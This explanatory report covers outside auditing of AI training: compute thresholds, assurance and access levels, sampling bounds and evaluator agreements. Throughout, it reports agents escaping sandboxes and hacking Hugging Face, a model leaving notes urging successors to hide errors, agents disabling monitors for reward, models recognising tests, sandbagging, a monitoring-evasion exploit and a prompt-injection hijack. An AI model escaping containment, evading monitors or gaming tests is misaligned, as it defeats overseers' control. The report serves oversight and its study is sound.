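# Outside audit and inspection of AI training: access, legal authority and enforcement

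## What is a training run, and what would outsiders inspect?

In an outside audit or inspection of AI training, people who do not work for an AI developer examine how it builds its models. They may be researchers the company has invited or officials who can demand records by law. Some proposals would add inspectors from other countries. For now, most of this work happens by invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contracts for it are usually written case by case, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

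A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A commercial model usually takes several runs of different kinds, and each kind leaves different evidence.

### The stages of training

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, wants to build a new language model. It starts with pretraining, for which it collects trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, the software measures how far off the predictions were and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions.

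Fine-tuning is a shorter run on a much smaller set of examples, which Larkfield picks to show the behaviour it wants. It may take only hours, and it is nearly impossible to detect from outside the building.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers increasingly use this stage to train agents, which are models that operate software and take many steps on their own. The agents practise in sandboxes, simulated computer systems that the developer tries to seal off from the real internet. This stage matters a lot for outside oversight because the agent executes commands, whereas a model in pretraining only processes text. If the sandbox leaks, the agent can affect other people's systems months before any release.

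### How large is a run?

Laws and treaty proposals measure the size of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For pretraining there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has two parts. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which adds 4. If Larkfield's model has 10^12 active parameters and trains on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. 10^26 FLOP is a threshold in American law and bills, including California's SB 53.

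Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only these "active" parameters count toward the compute. If Larkfield's model had five trillion parameters in total and one trillion active, an outsider who used the total would overestimate the compute fivefold.

The rule fits reinforcement learning badly, since the model first has to generate its attempts, and the developer may discard many of them before they change any parameters. Suppose Larkfield trims its data to 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which brings pretraining down to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither run reaches the threshold alone, but together they pass it, so whether Larkfield crosses it depends on whether the rule that sets the threshold adds them together. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability (within about a year of the best systems) rather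 than compute, because capability relates more directly to risk. They are probably right about risk, though compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

If each of Larkfield's chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in a well-run cluster, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. With cooling and networking, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

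### What a run leaves behind

Chips and electricity are the hardest traces to hide but among the least informative. A steady draw of 40 megawatts suggests large-scale computing, but Larkfield might be training a model or serving customers with an old one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists hardware, network, power and cooling specifications among the things evaluators may need. It places full access to that infrastructure at the deepest of its three access levels, along with full access to a model's parameters.

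Inspectors can learn more about Larkfield's intent from the code and the data. The training code records the procedure, and the reinforcement learning tasks and graders show which behaviour Larkfield rewarded, including behaviour it rewarded by accident.

Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training. Larkfield makes them mainly to avoid losing weeks of work if hardware fails, but they also let an outsider test the model at successive points and find out roughly when a capability or an unwanted behavior appeared. They are large (a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes), so a developer with no reason to keep the early ones may well delete them.

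Logs record which chips ran which job, how the run progressed and what the agents did. Brundage and colleagues also list compute accounting records, including a reconciliation of the compute a developer declared with the compute its machines logged.

Staff also know things about a run, such as why somebody restarted it or who saw a warning and decided it was harmless. Much of this is never written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees are the people who tell outside researchers what they are missing.

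Some of this access now exists. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, named four outside groups that would work with its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The list, which OpenAI offered as a set of examples, does not include compute records. The developer supplies nearly everything on it, so outsiders still need a way to find out whether there was another run that nobody mentioned.

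### Why attention moved to training and internal use

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to this. First, some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Second, many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, for example whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

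Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) already distinguished tests of finished or partly trained systems from audits of training design, meaning the data, the compute and the plan of the experiment. Interest in auditing training grew after unreleased models did damage in 2026.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the platform's systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, of which about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep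 the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated separately. The main model involved was an internal research model, so a check just before release would have come too late.

Two further incidents occurred in the outside testers' own environments. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two of these events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. Irregular, a security testing firm, told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website during a test. Both testers were working with reduced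 safeguards to measure what the models could do. These cases somewhat complicate the argument for more access, because the accidents happened during outside testing.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got out of its sandbox and reached an external chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then paused training, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), which largely restates a company announcement.

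The total number of incidents is disputed. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents by the time California sued. The higher figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested it. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged break-ins by their own systems.

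It is less clear that outsiders with more access would have prevented the July attack. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, and advised that there was no need to stop it. The responders had the evidence but misjudged it. An outsider reading the same logs might have judged better, but would still have needed a way to make the company act.

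### Evaluation, audit, inspection, verification and enforcement

Suppose Larkfield has said publicly that its current run will stay below 10^26 FLOP and that it halts any run in which an agent leaves the sandbox.

An outside group that gives one of Larkfield's checkpoints a set of hacking tasks and counts how many it solves is conducting an evaluation. It learns what the model can do, and nothing about whether Larkfield keeps its promises. (Usage varies here. Hurel and colleagues confine third-party evaluation to a model's capabilities, safety properties and security, while Brundage and colleagues extend evaluation to the organisation running the model.)

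An audit would use the second statement as its standard. An independent firm would review Larkfield's incident records, interview the engineers on duty and give an opinion on whether the company did what it said. The standard has to be substantive because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, confirming a trivial claim, such as that a company thought about safety before deployment, is worth little.

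Inspection means that an official examines Larkfield's data centre, machines or records under a right of entry or access, however much or little that right lets them see. An inspector with a narrow warrant may well see less than an auditor Larkfield has invited in.

Verification means gathering evidence that Larkfield is keeping a rule or agreement, without taking its word for it. To verify the first statement, someone might compare the declared parameters and tokens with chip logs and electricity use. Audits, inspections and measurements taken from outside the site can all supply such evidence.

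If the run turns out to be too large, Larkfield could still carry on. Enforcement means an authority fines the company or orders it to stop, and it requires the power to do those things, which an evaluator or auditor does not gain through skill.

### Where an outsider's authority comes from

Apollo similarly wrote in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. An outsider can get authority over Larkfield's training from a contract, a statute, a court order or a treaty.

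Under a contract, the outsider has the rights that Larkfield grants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal deployment under "scoped rules of access". Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

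A statute applies whether or not Larkfield agrees. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess systemic risks, and SB 53 exposes a developer to penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework.

A court order binds the particular company before the court. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which was written with AI in mind. Its claims are still allegations, but if the state wins, a judge could dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

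Treaties bind states. Under a safeguards agreement, for example, a state accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and must then ensure that the operators of its nuclear plants let the inspectors in. No treaty gives inspectors a comparable right to inspect AI training. If one did, Larkfield's government would have consented to the inspections, and Larkfield might have had no say.

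Arrangements do not always fit one of these sources. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it, which Not For Private Gain has catalogued. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to all of this, but it needed the attorneys general's permission.

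## What must an auditor see to check a claim about training?

An auditor with a right to examine Larkfield's training must decide what to ask for based on the claim being checked. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes assessments in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Suppose Larkfield has finished training a coding agent and claims that "this reinforcement learning run did not reward subversion". Testing the finished agent cannot settle this, because an agent that behaves well now may have been rewarded for bad behaviour earlier in the run. The auditor needs evidence from the run itself, and how much they can conclude depends on how much of that evidence they see.

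### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The table condenses their descriptions and example conclusions. (An API is the interface through which outside software sends a model requests and receives its answers.)

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What may escape the auditor |
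|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API; the company's own statements about training | Three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed runs; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; compute records; staff from several teams | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
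| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | No undisclosed run exceeds an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; the chips themselves; facilities, at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

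The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the sampled parts resemble the rest. This is enough to catch sloppiness or a company that reports only its favourable test results. An AAL-3 auditor assumes much less and should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, so they designed AAL-4 for such cases, including checks between rival countries.

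Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They wrote in January 2026, when auditors could already carry out AAL-1, and expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027 with heavy investment.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on Larkfield's chips would cost about $140 million in computing alone, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour.

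### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels (AL1 to AL3) by what the developer provides. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access. They send the model requests and read its outputs, including its written reasoning. They can also query earlier checkpoints and a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues think this supports basic assurance and will mostly reveal obvious problems.

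AL2, or "grey-box" access, also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, see the probability it gave each token, and read a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. Evaluators can then estimate more reliably what the model can do at its most dangerous.

AL3 is "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine the model's internals, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Evaluators also get full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. They may find hidden capabilities or behaviours that questioning the model could not reveal.

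Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and a longer one for AL3. They take the 20-day figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

The two scales do not match exactly. AAL-2 calls for grey-box access and AAL-3 for white-box access, but an evaluator with AL3 access to one model for five weeks could learn a great deal about it without learning anything about a second run that Larkfield never mentioned. More importantly for Larkfield's claim, none of the three access levels lists the graders that scored the model during reinforcement learning. Charnock and colleagues wrote their lists for people testing dangerous capabilities, who can do much of their work without knowing what the graders rewarded, but someone checking a claim about rewards needs to know this.

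The labels' meanings also vary between papers. Hurel and colleagues adopted AL1 to AL3 a few months later but moved the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. A contract that promises "AL1 access" therefore leaves it unclear whether the auditor can see that reasoning, which is one of the most useful kinds of evidence. An auditor would do better to have the contract list each item.

### Did the run reward subversion?

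Larkfield's claim is a version of one that real developers now have to make. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion, which Apollo defines as attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that its developer uses to align and control it or its successors.

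UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that, during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An auditor would want to know whether attempts with such notes scored better than those without.

Larkfield trains its agents by having them fix bugs. A grader runs tests on each repair and awards one point if they all pass within ten minutes. A monitoring script slows the machine down, and some agents switch it off and finish sooner. Nobody at Larkfield meant to reward this, but agents that disable the monitor pass more often, so training makes disabling it more common. Larkfield's claim that it did not reward subversion is therefore true only in the sense that nobody wrote a grader to do so. An auditor should hold Larkfield to the stronger claim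 that no attempt scored better because it was subversive, which is false, because the scores shape the model.

Apollo Research calls an in-depth study of this kind a training-run assessment. Its list of possible evidence includes checkpoints, the model's attempts at its tasks, the practice environments, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. For Larkfield, the auditor would start with the reward code, which shows that the grader checks only the tests and the time taken, so disabling the monitor carries no penalty. Where the grader is itself a model, the auditor also needs its instructions and the ability to run it on invented attempts. Without the reward code, the auditor can see which attempts scored well but has to guess why, and cannot tell how the grader would have scored an attempt outside the sample.

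Reward code shows which behavior could have been rewarded. To find out what the agents did, the auditor needs a sample of their outputs, with the commands they ran, their reasoning and their scores. The auditor also needs the scores of other attempts at the same task, because many training methods reinforce the attempts that scored higher than the rest of their group. A subversive attempt with a mediocre score can still shape the model if the others scored lower. If Larkfield supplies only the code, the auditor knows that a loophole existed but not whether any agent used it.

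Checkpoints help an auditor work out when a behaviour changed. If one checkpoint disables the monitor in 1% of test tasks and the next does so in 15%, something in the training between them probably strengthened the behaviour, even if the sampled outputs missed it. An auditor who gets only the final model cannot tell whether the agent never learned to disable the monitor, learned to and later lost the behaviour, or learned to hide it.

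An auditor also needs records of interventions during training, which are easy to overlook. Suppose Larkfield's engineers noticed the problem halfway through, fixed the grader and carried on. An auditor who read only the final code would see the repaired version and conclude that the loophole never existed. The records also show how staff responded. If they penalised agents for writing about the monitor in their reasoning, the agents may have stopped mentioning it while still switching it off. After a joint study, OpenAI and Apollo warned more generally that training that makes reasoning less transparent could conceal misalignment instead of removing it, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

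Interviews can fill gaps in these records, for instance by revealing that a set of logs exists. They are weak evidence on their own, since people forget things and have reasons to protect their employer. METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, combines interviews with transcripts and a study of the training conditions. Interview findings can also be hard to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

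The auditor does not need to repeat the run. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes a "methodology review", in which outsiders examined the methods and evidence behind experiments that few of them have the infrastructure to run. An auditor could go further with little extra work by rerunning Larkfield's grader on saved outputs and checking that the scores match. They should also use their own detector to look for subversion. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats using an assessor's own methods as a separate kind of assessment, because it tests whether a safety conclusion holds under a different approach.

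If Larkfield refuses any of this without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing practice allows. At the least, the auditor should report that they could not check the point. Otherwise, a reader might assume they checked it and found no problem.

### What a clean sample shows

Larkfield's run produced 10 million outputs. The auditor examines 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no violations. A violation is an output in which an agent subverted its controls and gained from it. What can the auditor infer about the outputs that were not examined?

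If a fraction p of all outputs are violations, the chance that a single random output is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − p)^3,000. The auditor wants the largest p that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. By convention, "plausibly" means with a probability of at least 5%, so they solve

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

and get p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%. There is a shortcut for this. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the 95% upper bound after n clean outputs is about 3/n. Here it is 3/3,000.

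Since 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the run contained no more than about 10,000 violations. To lower that limit to 100, they would need a clean sample of about 300,000, which is far too many for people to read.

They would probably use software or another model to search the outputs, and it will miss some violations. If the detector catches a fraction s of them, the bound becomes

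3 / (n × s)

With n = 3,000 and a detector that catches half of all violations (s = 0.5), the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 outputs. The auditor can estimate s by planting known violations among the outputs and counting how many the detector flags. This estimate is probably too high, because the auditor can plant only violations that somebody has thought of. For a kind of subversion that nobody has imagined, s may be close to zero, and then the sample gives no useful bound.

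The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list. Larkfield must not choose the sample, and the list must include any outputs that it deleted or never logged. Incomplete records are a realistic worry. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in the summer of 2026 and found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. Even a large sample of monitored actions would miss all of these.

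Reading the reward code lets an auditor detect a problem with far fewer samples. Suppose the run used 500 kinds of task with 20,000 outputs each, and the faulty grader affected only one kind, where the agent switched off the monitor in half the outputs. That makes 10,000 violations among 10 million outputs, and a random sample of 3,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. An auditor who has read the code and suspects that task can draw 20 outputs from it alone, which cuts the chance of missing the problem to about one in a million. This is the best reason to insist on seeing the code, even when Larkfield offers many outputs instead.

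### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's objection about models that recognise tests also applies when the auditor moves from the run's records to testing a checkpoint. OpenAI and Apollo found in their joint study that models often became more aware of being evaluated. Digital Watch reports that this awareness can suppress visible scheming without changing the model's underlying aims.

Suppose a Larkfield checkpoint disables the monitor in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of the auditor's tests and never disables it in those. Its rate in testing is then 0.2%. An auditor running 300 tests would see no violations about 55% of the time, compared with about 5% if the checkpoint behaved as it does in ordinary tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in testing, and a model that recognised every test would pass them all.

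The outputs saved from the run are less vulnerable to this, because they are the events the claim describes. If the agents behaved well throughout training because they could tell it was training, the run still did not reward subversion. Larkfield's claim would be true, but it would be poor evidence of how the agents will behave once they work inside the company.

One remedy is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, which works only while that reasoning remains readable and accurate. Another is to examine the model's internals, and Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper white-box access for this reason. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which access to activations helped reveal "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. But that evidence came from openly available models, and in January they reported that external evaluators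 had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed ones. OpenAI's current pilot includes Goodfire, a firm that will study model internals during training, so better evidence may come soon. Until then, an auditor who finds nothing in behavioural tests should give that result less weight than the sample size suggests.

### Protecting secrets, and what it costs

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read a model's internals, including its parameters. Even a model's answers to ordinary queries can help someone learn how to bypass its safeguards.

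To check Larkfield's claim, the auditor can query the checkpoints through an API while they stay on Larkfield's servers, so it doesn't need a copy of the model. But it does need the tasks and graders, which may be among Larkfield's most valuable secrets. A person who has dealt with the labs told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

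One solution is a secure room, where the auditor reads sensitive material on the company's premises and takes nothing away. Companies considering a merger already use similar "clean rooms". During their review of OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the building. The auditor sees the real material but has less freedom to use their own tools or consult colleagues elsewhere. An escort also learns which files interest the auditor, and an engineer may speak less frankly in front of a colleague. Brundage and colleagues want test environments to prevent the company from observing or influencing an auditor's tests, which is difficult under constant supervision. A reasonable compromise might be for Larkfield to control what enters and leaves the room without watching the work inside it.

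Supervised queries reveal less. The auditor writes a question, such as how many attempts switched off the monitor and what they scored on average, and Larkfield's system runs it and returns only the totals. The query can run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that hides the data from the auditor and the auditor's test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that were not in production. The auditor learns only about problems they thought to ask about. A count of disabled monitors, for example, would not show that the agents were leaving odd notes for their successors, which someone reading outputs in a room might notice. The auditor also has to trust that the query ran on the complete data.

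Redaction is easy and familiar, but its effect on an audit depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose Larkfield removes 150 of the 3,000 sampled outputs before the auditor sees them, because they contain trade secrets. Even if the remaining 2,850 are clean, the auditor can't report the earlier bound of about 0.1% on the violation rate, because Larkfield chose which outputs to remove and they may not resemble the rest. In the worst case, all 150 are violations, which is 5% of the sample and corresponds to half a million outputs in the whole run. The auditor could avoid this problem by reading the 150 in a secure room.

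Redaction after an audit is finished reduces everyone's confidence in the result except the auditor's. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so outside readers could not judge whether the missing details would have changed their assessment.

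## What access have developers granted by agreement?

METR and Redwood accepted those redactions as a condition of access. Almost everyone who examines AI training from outside depends on terms like these, which vary widely in what the outsider may see and say afterwards.

### Testing by government institutes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave each body.

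CAISI had spent more than a year testing what OpenAI's models could do in hacking, chemistry and biology. In July 2025 it also worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI got early access to learn how the product worked and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which puts hostile instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

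UK AISI got deeper access. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor for it. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

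Both institutes had generous access, but only for examining what a model or product could do and how well its safeguards held. Neither received the reward code, training data or series of checkpoints that an auditor would need to check Larkfield's claim about its reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also decided how to respond to the reports. In response to some, it changed a product; for others, it changed how it enforced its policies or retrained the software that detects misuse. This account comes from OpenAI, which naturally emphasizes problems it solved. It is still fairly good evidence that access matters, because UK AISI found failures that would have been much harder for an attacker without its tools to find.

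Private evaluators have tested new models on similar terms. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists four evaluations of OpenAI models that METR carried out in partnership with the company between April 2025 and June 2026, and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. For the June evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards). METR could also read the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

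### The promises of September 2026

The Hugging Face attack made these arrangements look inadequate. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. Anthropic promised them employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also bring in embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access", according to thezvi.

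The phrase is vague, but it implies a different starting point from the earlier agreements. A company usually gives a new engineer broad access and then restricts particular things, whereas an outside tester starts with nothing and has to ask for each item, which requires knowing that it exists.

Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the plan in October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Amodei has since published a second essay, which sets out what he wants from AI legislation. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, the essay also describes steps Anthropic has taken towards those aims on its own.

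On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

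The accord fits on one page. Reuters notes that it includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how to conduct the reviews. It therefore requires much less of OpenAI than Altman had promised 17 days earlier. A company could arguably comply by hiring an auditor of its choice for two weeks and showing them a few documents.

When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's separate pledge, and reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from it. OpenAI has not said that it dropped the pledge, and it calls the November agreements a first phase.

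### The negotiations over publication

Both companies had also promised that evaluators would be free to publish. Amodei said in September that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in its talks with some evaluators.

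The companies feared that an evaluator's staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that bar covered whole organisations and not only individuals, it would seriously limit the choice of evaluators, since few groups can do this work and at least one of them, METR, tests models from both companies.

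Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides get to know each other. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will need Anthropic's approval to publish, which seems to conflict with what Amodei said in September.

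OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

A right to redact a report is better for the public than a right to approve it, because a company that can only redact has to let the conclusion stand, while one with a right of approval can block a report because it dislikes the conclusion. But if the company redacts the evidence for a finding, readers have to take the finding on trust, and how much it can redact depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent. At an AI developer, confidential information could include nearly everything of interest.

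Developers can influence a report beyond their formal rights. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they stood by their findings and that, apart from the nonpublic information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

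### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for secure on-site workplaces, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Within these protocols, the four agreements differ a lot. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, much of which thezvi quotes, and on the assessors' own terms, including those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

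| Assessor | What it will assess | What OpenAI will open | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; records of interventions; monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
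| METR (a first phase on one run) | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI may have missed | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's outputs in training and tests; monitoring records for the run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with raw reasoning; selected tests and results; many transcripts; safety documents; researchers who can explain them | A report under its own editorial control, subject to redaction and with no results on internal-only models |
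| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work as it proceeds |

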